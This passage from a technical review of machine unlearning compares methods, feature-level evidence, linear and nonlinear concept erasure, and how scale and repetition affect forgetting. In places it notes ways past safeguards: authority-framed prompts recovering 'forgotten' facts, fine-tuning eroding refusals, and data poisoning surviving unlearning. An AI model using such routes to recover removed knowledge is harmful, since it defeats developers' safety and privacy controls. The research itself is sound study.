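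Dolgova and colleagues then work out what three unlearning methods would do here. Training on random labels, with or without fine-tuning on the retain set, settles at a fixed ratio:

strength of shortcut ÷ strength of product feature = (1 − share forgotten) ÷ (2 × share forgotten)

With 1% of the data forgotten, this ratio is 49.5, while the reference's ratio goes to zero. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the reference's balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining, which removes the reason for using it.

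The example is artificial because it was designed to make the cancellation exact, which requires the numbers in the 1% of forgotten examples to be about ten times as large as those in the rest. It proves that removal can require learning, but it doesn't show how often real deletions require it.

### Eight methods on a small image model

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Dolgova and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on ViT-Tiny, a small image model, using CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five. They removed one class from each group, a fifth of the training data. Networks trained from different random starts don't all learn the same features, so the team trained 20 models for each method and 20 reference models. They defined a feature as a pattern of responses to the images that recurs across a set of 20 models. Their *feature discrepancy*, which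 runs from 0 to 1, is the share of one set's features that have no close match in the other, with strong features counting more.

Retraining itself removed some of the original model's features and introduced new ones to a similar extent. None of the eight methods came close to the reference on the forgotten images. Some stayed near the original model, while others moved far from it without getting nearer to the reference.

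The standard scores revealed little about what remained in the model. The representation unlearning method was the closest to the reference on ordinary accuracy, yet it had the largest discrepancy on the forgotten images. When a new head was trained on the retained classes alone, every method scored 0.0% on the forgotten classes, because a head can't predict a class it was never trained on, whatever the features contain. This included influence unlearning, even though its original head had still classified all the forgotten images correctly.

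The differences appeared when Dolgova and colleagues trained new heads for a different task, recognising 102 kinds of flower from the frozen features. The table shows the accuracy and how many of the reference's features were missing on the flower images.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten classes, own head | Reference features missing | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 0.000 | 90.3% |
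| Original | – | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Accuracy mostly falls as more features are missing, with gradient difference as the main exception. Influence unlearning scores best among the unlearned models even though it forgot nothing, so counting missing features isn't enough to test removal. Dolgova and colleagues therefore also count features that the unlearned model has and the reference lacks. When they trained new heads on the retain set and half of the forgotten images, models with a larger two-way discrepancy were generally further from the reference's accuracy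 on the forget set. Influence unlearning and the original model formed a separate cluster.

To test whether the mismatch causes these differences, they edited the features of the SalUn models. Adding the missing features from the reference recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and pet photographs, while adding random ones did not. Adding the missing features and deleting the surplus ones also brought relearning closer to the reference's. Deleting the surplus features and adding random ones helped too, but less. This is fairly strong evidence that the mismatch matters. The edits can't be used as a repair, though, because they require the retrained model that unlearning was supposed to make unnecessary.

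The pattern was similar in a ResNet, including when the deleted images made up only 4.6% of the data and were chosen because they had a blue or green border that revealed the subject. When one class was removed from a dataset of house numbers, most methods left the model close to the original.

### From image models to language models

The experiments by Gao, Yong, Dolgova and their colleagues all use image models, and their figures may not carry over to language models. The wings of an aeroplane are visible in its picture, so a reference trained on other classes can still separate aeroplanes. For an isolated fact, such as the answer "Bergen" to "Where was Lena Marwick born?", the input doesn't contain the answer, and a probe on the reference should do little better than a guess from the retained text. A high score on the unlearned model would then be stronger evidence of persistence than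 it is for images. A broad subject such as biology is probably closer to the image case, because a model can build many of the same features from permitted text.

Dolgova and colleagues' result about a single update is algebraic, so it also holds for a language model's output layer if all the layers below it are frozen. Fine-tuning usually changes those layers too, and the result doesn't establish how far the outputs would then diverge. It is also unknown whether a language model retrained without a few of its training documents would ever learn a new feature. Finding out would require retraining many models, which is infeasible for pretraining but feasible on TOFU.

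## Why some features resist erasure

Features tied to the forget set can survive unlearning because of how the model stored the knowledge or because of what the unlearning method does to it. Researchers have mostly studied these causes one at a time, and the quality of the evidence varies widely.

### Features shared with knowledge the model should keep

If a model stores Lena Marwick's biography partly in features that it also uses for other Norwegian writers, unlearning can't weaken those features without harming what the model knows about those writers. Superposition makes this sharing likely even between unrelated subjects.

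Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, looked for this overlap between entities such as people and brands. They first rescaled the hidden states to vary equally in every direction, because raw states all point in roughly the same direction. They called two entities superposed if the cosine between their rescaled states reached 0.9 in at least one layer. Superposed entities need not be related in meaning. In tests on three subject areas and two model families, removing knowledge of some entities also damaged knowledge of others superposed with them, but largely spared unrelated knowledge.

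If the directions for two entities have a cosine similarity of 0.9, deleting everything along one direction leaves the other with only 44% of its length, since √(1 − 0.9²) is 0.44. Repairing the second entity also tends to restore the first. A developer who wants to protect the model's utility therefore often stops early and leaves some of the forget set's content in the model.

Earlier studies had tested this idea only by changing the data or the unlearning method. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, changed the model instead. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. They used selective gradient masking for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. This method directs what the model learns from biology into a small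 reserved set of weights. With more masking, the final hidden states for biology articles were further from those for other articles, on three different measures.

They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods, none of which used information about the reserved weights. The methods were a weighted form of gradient ascent, RMU, and weight divergence, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. For each model, they measured how much the loss on retained articles had risen by the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

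| Method | Damage to retained articles, most entangled model ÷ least entangled models | Damage to neighbouring subjects, such as medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 | about 4 |
| RMU | about 4 | no clear order |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 | same order, but overlapping errors |

This is the most direct evidence that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging to retained knowledge, but it has limits. The error ranges overlap for weight divergence on the retained articles too, and RMU did so little damage to any model that a fourfold difference hardly matters in practice. The six models fell into two clusters, split between 40% and 60% masking, so they are weaker evidence of a steady relationship than six evenly spread results would be. Masking probably also concentrates biology in fewer weights, which might by itself help unlearning, and Wybitul and colleagues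 acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. They didn't try to restore the biology knowledge, so it is unknown whether the less entangled models lost it more thoroughly.

### Facts with many connections

A fact can also have many connections inside the forget set. Harry Potter's school house is linked to dozens of characters and events, while a minor character's house may appear in only one scene. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) asked whether well-connected facts are harder to remove.

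They built one network of names from the seven Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles on US senators of 2000–2010, linking names that appear together. Each prompt then gets a score:

connectedness = sum over the names in the prompt of (times mentioned × 0.85^steps)

where "steps" is the distance in the network to the nearest of a few central figures. A prompt that names one central figure and one person two steps away scores 1 + 0.85², or 1.72. They tested four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters before unlearning, after the "Who's Harry Potter" method, which trains on generic replacements, and after gradient ascent with a KL penalty.

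To test for a causal effect, they also reworded prompts to raise or lower the score without changing the question, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. The table shows the range of average correlations between the score and correct answers, and the share of correct answers before and after rewording.

| Model | Correlation with correct answers | After raising a low score | After lowering a high score |
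|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.39 to +0.51 | – | – |
| Generic replacements | +0.16 to +0.33 | 11% → 69% | 74% → 12% |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | −0.25 to −0.14 | 13% → 4% | 37% → 62% |

The sign flipped in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues conclude that training on replacements leaves the routes to a fact intact, so well-connected facts leak most. In their account, gradient ascent repeatedly changes the weights that many forget-set facts share, so it damages well-connected facts most.

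However, the score describes the prompt rather than the fact. Adding names gives the model more hints, which could explain the jump from 11% to 69% even if the model stores the fact in the same way. After gradient ascent, the same names may make the prompt look more like the text the model learned to avoid. Facts about central characters also appear more often in the training data, which may also help explain why models recall them well.

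Another of the study's results is hard to reconcile with its explanation. Prompts that appeal to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official...") had the highest average connectedness, so they should have drawn out fewer correct answers after gradient ascent. Instead, their rate of correct answers was 5 to 17 percentage points higher than that of the plain questions in all eight combinations.

Results by model size were mixed. On Harry Potter, larger models had a smaller relative gain from the authority prompts under both methods (correlations of −0.92 and −0.96). On the senators, larger models gained more after training on replacements (+0.87), but size made almost no difference after gradient ascent (−0.12). Each correlation is based on four models, so it must exceed 0.95 in magnitude to pass the usual 5% significance test.

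### Spare neurons

Even when a developer removes the neurons that respond to a concept, other neurons can come to respond to it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models to label names in text as people, places or organisations. They ranked all the neurons by how differently each one responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the models again on the labelling task.

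In DistilBERT, a small model with 66 million parameters, the labelling F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Neurons that responded strongly to place names had been most concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most concentrated two layers earlier. The neurons that took over tended to be ones that had already responded to something similar. For example, one that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also began responding to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

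This was an early demonstration that removing the neurons doesn't remove a model's ability to represent a concept, but it can't show that any knowledge survived the pruning. The retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names, so the model could have learned the concept afresh. Testing isolated facts, as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, would give better evidence of whether knowledge survived. The choice of neurons also mattered less in DistilGPT2, another of the models, where pruning the place-name neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Both versions later recovered fully.

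### One fact in several languages

Lizzo and Heck found that facts removed in English could still be accessible in Hindi script. They trace this to how the model divides a fact between languages. For each layer, their removal method trains a small matrix to capture the facts in one language, then subtracts it from the model's weights. The matrices for different languages overlap heavily, which suggests a large component shared across languages and a smaller one specific to each. Subtracting the shared component removed the facts in all the languages, while subtracting a language-specific component mainly affected that language.

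The division works better in one direction than in the other. The table gives forget quality for Llama 3, and Lizzo and Heck count values above 0.1 as success.

| Language of removal | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi in Latin letters | Hindi script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.174 | 0.040 |
| Hindi script | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 | 0.090 | 0.154 |

Removal in English seems to affect most of the shared component, while removal in Hindi script seems to affect little beyond Hindi. Similarly, in Aya 23, a multilingual model, removal in Chinese characters passed in Chinese (0.124) but failed in English (0.0005).

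The subtraction experiment is good evidence that the differences come from the weights and not only from the translated questions. But the facts are translations of TOFU's invented biographies, which models learn in fine-tuning, and pretraining may divide knowledge between languages differently. Llama 3 also started out weaker in Hindi script, with a utility of 0.41 compared with 0.62 in English.

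### Facts that follow from other facts

Some deleted facts can be inferred from related facts that the model still encodes. A model may no longer output that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still encode that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, the 2025 paper on correlated facts, measured this effect on 200 real facts already encoded in two models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters.

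After unlearning each fact, the researchers asked the model about related facts up to three steps away and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how well someone could infer the deleted fact from that collection alone. The effectiveness of unlearning is the average of

(rating before − rating after) ÷ rating before

In one case, a model had become uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner, which was enough for the judge to infer the answer.

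Counting such inferences lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half. Those percentages exaggerate the effect where unlearning had barely worked. One run's score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. In the 12 settings where the score for the fact alone was above 0.5, it fell by between 2% and 31%.

In ten of the same 12 settings, unlearning also changed more than a fifth of the model's answers about neighbouring facts. Removing only the target fact usually leaves neighbouring facts from which it can be inferred, even if no trace of the target itself remains. To prevent that inference, the developer must also decide which true and harmless facts to remove.

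### New suppressors over old knowledge

Unlearning itself can also train some neurons to suppress the targeted knowledge without removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) calls these *spurious unlearning neurons*. If later training disturbs them, the model can produce that knowledge again.

A simple example suggests why training would produce such suppressors. Suppose the score for "Bergen" is the sum of 100 weights, one of which is 2 while the others are 0. Every weight affects the sum equally, so gradient ascent lowers them all at the same rate. When the score reaches zero, each weight has fallen by 0.02. The original weight is still 1.98, and the other 99 together contribute −1.98. If later training resets those 99 weights to 0, the score returns to 1.98. A real network is far less uniform, but nothing in the forget loss favours reducing the original weight over changing other weights to cancel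 it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, tested this account by blocking the suppressors. For each weight they compute

attribution = weight × gradient of the log-probability of the unwanted answer

A positive value means the weight promotes the answer. Their first mask almost freezes every weight whose attribution is zero or negative, so unlearning mostly changes the weights that promote the answer. A second mask protects weights that matter for the retain set. To see what the first mask contributes, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it again and measured how often it still refused.

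| Version | Refusals before further fine-tuning | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9% | 54.8% | −8.1 points |
| Both masks | 91.0% | 88.6% | −2.4 |
| Without the mask that blocks suppressors | 90.5% | 81.2% | −9.3 |
| Random mask | 82.1% | 79.6% | −2.5 |

Removing the mask made the refusals much less durable, as the suppressor account predicts. But the original model lost 8.1 points even though it had nothing for the fine-tuning to undo, so part of the fall is a general effect of further training. With a random mask, the model also kept its refusals almost as well as with the full method, though it started from a lower rate, so limiting the updates in almost any way might have helped. Refusal is also a behaviour, and a change in it is weak evidence about stored knowledge.

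The mask mattered less for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned Llama models on a fifth of the forget set. This raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 37.6% to 52.4% in the model unlearned with gradient ascent, but only from 31.9% to 32.5% in the model unlearned with their own method. An earlier method, whose forget loss they borrowed, has no mask and did almost as well (32.4% to 33.4%). New suppressors probably explain some of the fragility of unlearning, but how much is uncertain.

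### Poisoned data

Unlearning can fail even when the developer knows exactly which training documents an attacker planted. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The tests used attacks that lower overall performance, attacks aimed at particular inputs, and one attack designed to measure unlearning. Across these attacks, the methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoned data, even with a relatively large computing budget, although some showed signs of being useful.

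One likely reason the effects of a poisoned document resist erasure is that the forget loss is calculated on the document, while the attacker cares about how the model responds to some other input. Unlearning can make the model unlikely to reproduce the document without changing its response to that input. A fact such as Marwick's birthplace is easier in this respect, because the developer knows which answer the model should stop giving.

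### What linear erasure guarantees

If a feature were simply a direction, a developer could delete it with a formula instead of training. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, provides such a formula and proves that, after the edit, no linear probe can predict the concept better than a guess that ignores the hidden state. This property is called *linear guardedness*.

The proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average score for a group, such as people born in Bergen, depends only on the group's average hidden state. For the usual losses, which are convex, the average loss on a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. If people from every city have the same average hidden state, the probe can therefore do no better than giving everyone the same answer. The converse also holds, so a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the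 same average hidden state. Equivalently, every number in the hidden state has zero covariance with the concept.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a hidden state and μ is the average of all the states. The matrix W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the part of x that is linearly related to the concept.

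For example, a two-number hidden state might be (3, 1) for Bergen and (−3, 1) for Oslo. If both cities are equally common, the average μ is (0, 1), and only the first number is correlated with the city. LEACE subtracts 3 from the first number for Bergen and adds 3 for Oslo, so both states become (0, 1).

LEACE reduced linear prediction of a person's gender to chance on short biographies processed by a frozen BERT model, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. *LEACE* also reports erasing a concept from every layer of a network, fitting the formula to one layer at a time because each edit changes what the next layer receives. Erasing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model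 was clearly using the part-of-speech information. *LEACE* leaves tests on much narrower concepts, which would include one author's birthplace, to future work.

### A concept that linear erasure misses

The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose the hidden state is (A, B), where A and B are independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The concept is their product, Z = AB, which is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, or "exclusive or".

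The covariance of A with the concept is

E[A × AB] − E[A] × E[AB] = E[B] − 0 = 0

because A² is always 1. The covariance of B with the concept is zero for the same reason. When Z is +1, the state is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), with an average of (0, 0). When Z is −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the average is again (0, 0). Linear guardedness therefore already holds. P is zero, the formula gives r(x) = x, and LEACE changes nothing.

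A linear probe trained with the usual loss will give Z = +1 a probability of 50% in all four states. But Z is the product of the two numbers in each state, so a quadratic classifier can always predict it correctly. The guarantee about linear probes covers their loss but not their accuracy, so a line that separates (1, 1) from the other three states still labels three of the four correctly.

An MLP in a later layer can compute nonlinear functions, such as a product AB, so the language model might keep using a concept that no linear probe on the earlier layer can find. *LEACE* also raises the possibility that a model trained under linear erasure would learn to store the concept in a form that linear probes can't detect.

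### When the concept is tied to something worth keeping

Linear erasure can leave information behind even for linear probes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove this for a concept that is associated with something the developer wants to keep. Suppose the developer wants to erase whether a writer was born in Bergen and keep whether the writer is Norwegian. Let m₁ be the average hidden state for Norwegian writers and m₀ the average for the rest. Assume that birth in Bergen is linearly unreadable within each of these groups, so that writers born there have the same average as the others in their group. Then

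average for Bergen − average for elsewhere = β(m₁ − m₀)

where β is the share of Norwegians among writers born in Bergen minus their share among writers born elsewhere. If the shares are 95% and 5%, β is 0.9. LEACE requires the left side to be zero, which forces m₁ and m₀ to be equal, and nationality becomes linearly unreadable too. If nationality stays readable after LEACE, then birth in Bergen must still be readable among the Norwegians, among the others, or in both groups.

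He and colleagues confirmed this on image models. In chest X-rays, they erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The erasure looked successful because a probe that ignored the diagnosis did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They also point out that LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the formula. Their own variant removes the differences within each diagnosis group and preserves more of the diagnosis, but the diagnosis can still be used to predict the tube.

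### Nonlinear erasers

Hiding a concept from nonlinear probes is much harder than hiding it from linear ones. Some methods train a nonlinear probe to detect the concept and change the hidden states until it fails, but a different probe may still succeed. Others use a kernel to define the family of curved boundaries they protect against, but erasers fitted with one kernel have generalised poorly to other kernels.

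Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, take another approach. An encoder turns the hidden state x into a new representation z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the correct value of the concept. Training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × dependence between z and the concept

The measure of dependence is zero only if z and the concept Z are statistically independent, so a value of zero also rules out nonlinear relationships. The decoder receives Z separately, so z does not need to contain it. In the XOR example, the encoder could keep A and discard B. A alone contains no information about Z, and the decoder can recover B as A × Z, so only the concept is lost.

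Simai and colleagues prove that if a method achieves both perfect rebuilding and full independence, it removes the concept completely and keeps everything else. On the BERT biographies, their method lowered gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear method, kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it was trained with the profession labels.

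The proof describes an ideal result that training on a finite sample may not achieve. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the hidden state, which is false for related concepts such as birthplace and nationality. In simulations, small departures from independence did little harm. With Llama's hidden states, a probe still predicted gender correctly 63% of the time at the setting that kept profession accuracy at 81%, and a stronger probe might do better.

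*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can both hide a concept from every nonlinear probe and preserve the rest of the hidden state, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a network could store the concept like an encrypted message, and a developer who can't decode it can't tell which part of the hidden state to remove.

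## How model size, repetition and the number of deletions affect the result

Most unlearning experiments use a model of 1 to 8 billion parameters, treat every fact in the forget set alike and handle a single deletion request. A developer who had removed Lena Marwick's birthplace from such a model would still need to know whether the method works for a much larger model, for a celebrity whose birthplace appears in thousands of documents, or for a thousand novelists whose requests arrive over several years. Studies that vary these conditions often disagree, largely because they test different things after unlearning.

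### Repeated facts

Krishnan and colleagues used invented biographies to measure the effect of repetition. Each of the 10,000 people had a short biography and six questions about facts such as birth city and employer. Half of the people formed the retain group, and the rest formed three groups of about 1,670. Biographies in one of these three, the high-count group, appeared ten times as often, with the wording chosen anew each time. The researchers trained GPT-2 models of 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters on all the biographies, but only on the retain group's questions. The models still scored about 80% on questions about the other groups, so they had learned to extract facts from prose.

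The researchers then unlearned one kind of fact, such as the employer, for either the high-count or the low-count group, training only on questions and answers, not the biographies. They tested each model by asking it the questions and by giving it the start of a biography to complete. Because they had assigned the facts at random, a retrained reference model could only guess how a biography continues. A high completion score is therefore good evidence that the fact is still in the model.

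In the 20-million-parameter model, the score on questions about employers fell well below 20% for both groups, but the completion score fell about 20 points further for the low-count group than for the high-count group. A test that used only questions would have made the repeated and unrepeated facts look equally forgotten. The high-count facts survived better at all four model sizes, and with SimNPO as well as gradient ascent.

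Two details limit what we can conclude about repetition from this result. The extra copies were worded differently, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show that varied wording changes how a model stores a fact. Variety may therefore account for part of the effect. Training also ran for 100 passes over the data, so the models had processed even a low-count biography about 100 times. The result may differ for a fact that appears once in a real pretraining collection.

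Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data is public. They used capitals of countries, authors of books and a mixed set of facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often the two names in it appear within 200 tokens of each other in the training data. They made the model unlearn 100 facts from either the most or the least frequent third, with median counts at least 100 times apart. For the same loss of utility, the score on reworded questions usually fell less for the frequent facts. Where it fell as far as for the rare facts, the model could still judge whether a given answer was true or false, and its score on that test never dropped below 99%. The true-or-false score fell further for the rare facts.

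These frequencies weren't assigned at random, and a frequent fact such as France's capital also has more connections to other facts, which could also make it harder to remove. The invented biographies don't have this problem, so together the two experiments are good evidence that repetition makes a fact harder to remove. A method that removes facts about an obscure novelist may therefore fail on a famous one.

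Unlearning can also look less effective than it is when many people share the same answer. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on 60 invented people. After unlearning five of these people, the models still gave their gender correctly 100% of the time and their medication 98.7% of the time, but their ID number only 30.7% of the time. The correct medication was "None" for 41 of the 60 people, so a model that had never encountered the five would often get it right too.

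A model trained with too little repetition may have nothing to forget. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on two existing unlearning benchmarks and found that it had learned few of the names and other personal details. Such a model would get a good forget score without any unlearning. Their own benchmark has 100 questions per person, and after training on it, the same model reproduced 91.5% of the details.

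### Larger language models

In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment with gradient ascent, larger models did worse on the questions after unlearning but kept more of their ability to complete the biographies. Suppose a small model answers 20% of the questions and completes 50% of the biographies, while a larger one answers 10% and completes 80%. An evaluator who tests only with questions, the format used for unlearning, will conclude that the larger model forgot more, although it has kept more of the facts.

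One plausible reason is that the forget loss covered only answers to questions. A larger model may be better able to change those answers without changing how it continues a biography. Krishnan and colleagues take the result as a sign that complete erasure gets harder with size, but they didn't test the mechanism, and their largest purpose-built model had only 210 million parameters.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, reach a more encouraging conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on TOFU and measured how much of each answer the models repeated, for the original questions and for reworded ones. Before unlearning, both scores grew with the number of parameters N roughly as

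score = C × N^a

with a = 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the reworded ones. A tenfold increase in size thus multiplies the first score by about 1.86 and the second by 1.29, until they approach their maximum of 1. After unlearning 10% of the authors, both scores ended in a similar range at every size, and the larger models had kept more utility.

This contradicts Krishnan and colleagues less than it seems to. In their study of model size, Di Gennaro and colleagues used questions in both tests and had no test like biography completion. Krishnan and colleagues' larger models also looked well unlearned when tested with questions. The training formats differed too. Models learn TOFU's facts as questions and answers, the same format used to unlearn them, while the models trained on invented biographies also learned the facts from a prose version that was not used in unlearning.

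Part of the similarity between sizes may also come from the method. Di Gennaro and colleagues used SimNPO and their own method, MASC, which compares each token of a forgotten answer with the k likeliest alternatives:

restricted probability = e^z ÷ (e^z + sum of e^z′ over the k alternatives)

Here z is the model's score for the forgotten token and z′ its score for an alternative. Training stops when this probability exceeds a limit ρ for, on average, no more than a share α of the tokens in a small sample of forgotten answers. If a 20-token answer meets the condition with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, its exact wording has a probability of at most 0.5¹⁸, or about 4 in a million. MASC trains every model until it meets the same condition, which partly explains why their forget scores are similar. SimNPO has no such rule, so its results are better evidence that model size made little difference to these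 tests. Neither result rules out that the larger models could still reveal the fact in another format.

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and found that knowledge was harder to remove from the larger ones, with utility largely intact at every size. One target was Stephen King, whom the models had learned about in pretraining. The larger models had probably learned more about him, whereas fine-tuning on TOFU trains every model on the same material.

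### A claim of erasure at every size

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, claim "scale-independent true erasure" for standard models, by which they mean Llama and Mistral. Their method, KIF, looks for a direction d in the MLPs' activity that is specific to a person. While the model runs, a filter starts by removing the component along that direction:

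new h = h − (d · h)d

They then train small LoRA matrices to reproduce the resulting refusals, so that they can take the filter away.

Each model is scored on how often it still names the person and on EL10, a measure of the probability it gives to the name early in its reply. If the model names the person in at most 5% of replies, the result is called "true erasure" when EL10 is below 1 and "obfuscation" when EL10 is above 1. If the model names the person more often, the result is called "instability".

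| Model | Replies naming the person | EL10 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 0.00% | 0.064 | True erasure |
| Llama 3B | 0.00% | 3.06 | Obfuscation |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00% | 0.020 | True erasure |
| Llama 8B | 0.00% | 0.066 | True erasure |
| Qwen 3B | 6.67% | 0.028 | Instability |
| DeepSeek 3B | 13.33% | 33.20 | Instability |
| Qwen 8B | 3.33% | 11.03 | Obfuscation |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.00% | 6.19 | Obfuscation |
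| Qwen 14B | 0.00% | 0.038 | True erasure |

The result for Llama 3B contradicts the claim. The standard models also go up to only 8 billion parameters, since the one 14-billion-parameter model is a Qwen, which Mahmood and colleagues class as a reasoning model. They argue that reasoning models progress from instability to obfuscation to erasure as they grow, but the only evidence for the last step is one run of one model. The percentages are all multiples of 1/30, so Qwen 3B and Qwen 8B may differ by only one reply.

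EL10 also measures the probability of a name, and one of KIF's losses directly lowers that probability. A low value could therefore mean that the model has learned not to say the name. Mahmood and colleagues didn't try to recover the knowledge with jailbreaks or fine-tuning, so even their best results could be suppression rather than erasure.

### Larger vision-language models

For vision-language models, the effect of size changes direction between studies. Kwon and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both compared the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. The table shows how often the models gave correct personal details. Its figures from Kwon and colleagues are for questions that name the person. MMUN-Lang changes only the weights in the language part of the model that matter most to the forget set.

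| Study and method | Forgotten people, 7B | Forgotten people, 13B | Retained people, 7B | Retained people, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, gradient ascent | 27.1% | 40.0% | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Kwon and colleagues, NPO | 21.8% | 36.1% | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, gradient ascent | 97.6% | 54.8% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, MMUN-Lang | 42.4% | 42.4% | 94.5% | 94.6% |

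With gradient ascent, the larger model forgot less in one study and far more in the other. In both, the scores for forgotten and retained people moved together, as they would if training had changed one model more than the other. Kwon and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for both sizes, and these settings may well change a 13-billion-parameter model less. They suggest that larger models store facts more redundantly, which may be right, but this comparison can't separate that effect from the strength of the training.

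Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL show the same pattern. After MMUN-Lang, models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters gave 40.0%, 44.8% and 14.3% of the details they were meant to forget, and 79.5%, 93.7% and 64.0% of those they were meant to keep. The 8-billion-parameter model forgot the most of both. It would be fairer to tune the method separately for each size, match the models on utility and then compare forgetting. Shah and colleagues' tests on Harry Potter and US senators also gave mixed results by size.

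### More examples or more targets

A forget set can grow by gaining more examples of the same target or by gaining more targets. More examples can help. *RapidUn* (2025) varied the number of forget examples from 10 to 80 while keeping 120 retain examples. With gradient ascent, the attack that the training was meant to stop succeeded less often. Its success rate fell from 39% to 19%, and from 20% to 10% on unfamiliar inputs. The model's ability to predict clean text stayed about the same.

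The choice of forget examples also affects the result. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared two forget sets of 236 examples on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. One contained only direct examples of the target facts, and the other also included facts from which someone could infer them. For NPO with a retain loss, the second set raised the effectiveness score from 0.716 to 0.883 but lowered the score for nearby knowledge from 0.924 to 0.891. The other four methods showed the same trade-off.

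Deleting more targets usually damages the model more. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, the 2025 paper on correlated facts, found that larger forget sets reduced utility more and also damaged related facts that someone could have used to infer the deleted ones. When Sun and colleagues removed facts about five people instead of one, more information remained in 16 of 20 comparisons, less in two and the same amount in two. However, the benchmark has only 81 questions per person, split among four kinds of test, so the results for a single person are very noisy.

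On TOFU, removing more authors does not always worsen the results. Cong and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' method, which also unlearns a model's own sampled replies. Word overlap with the forgotten answers was 58% when they removed 1% of the authors and 36% when they removed 10%, while overall utility was nearly the same (0.72 and 0.70).

A collapse in forget quality can also be misleading, because a larger forget set lets the test detect smaller differences. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the score for in-context unlearning fell sharply when the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the authors. But the largest gap from the reference shrank from 20% of the questions to about 12%, so the method didn't necessarily get worse.

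### Requests that arrive one after another

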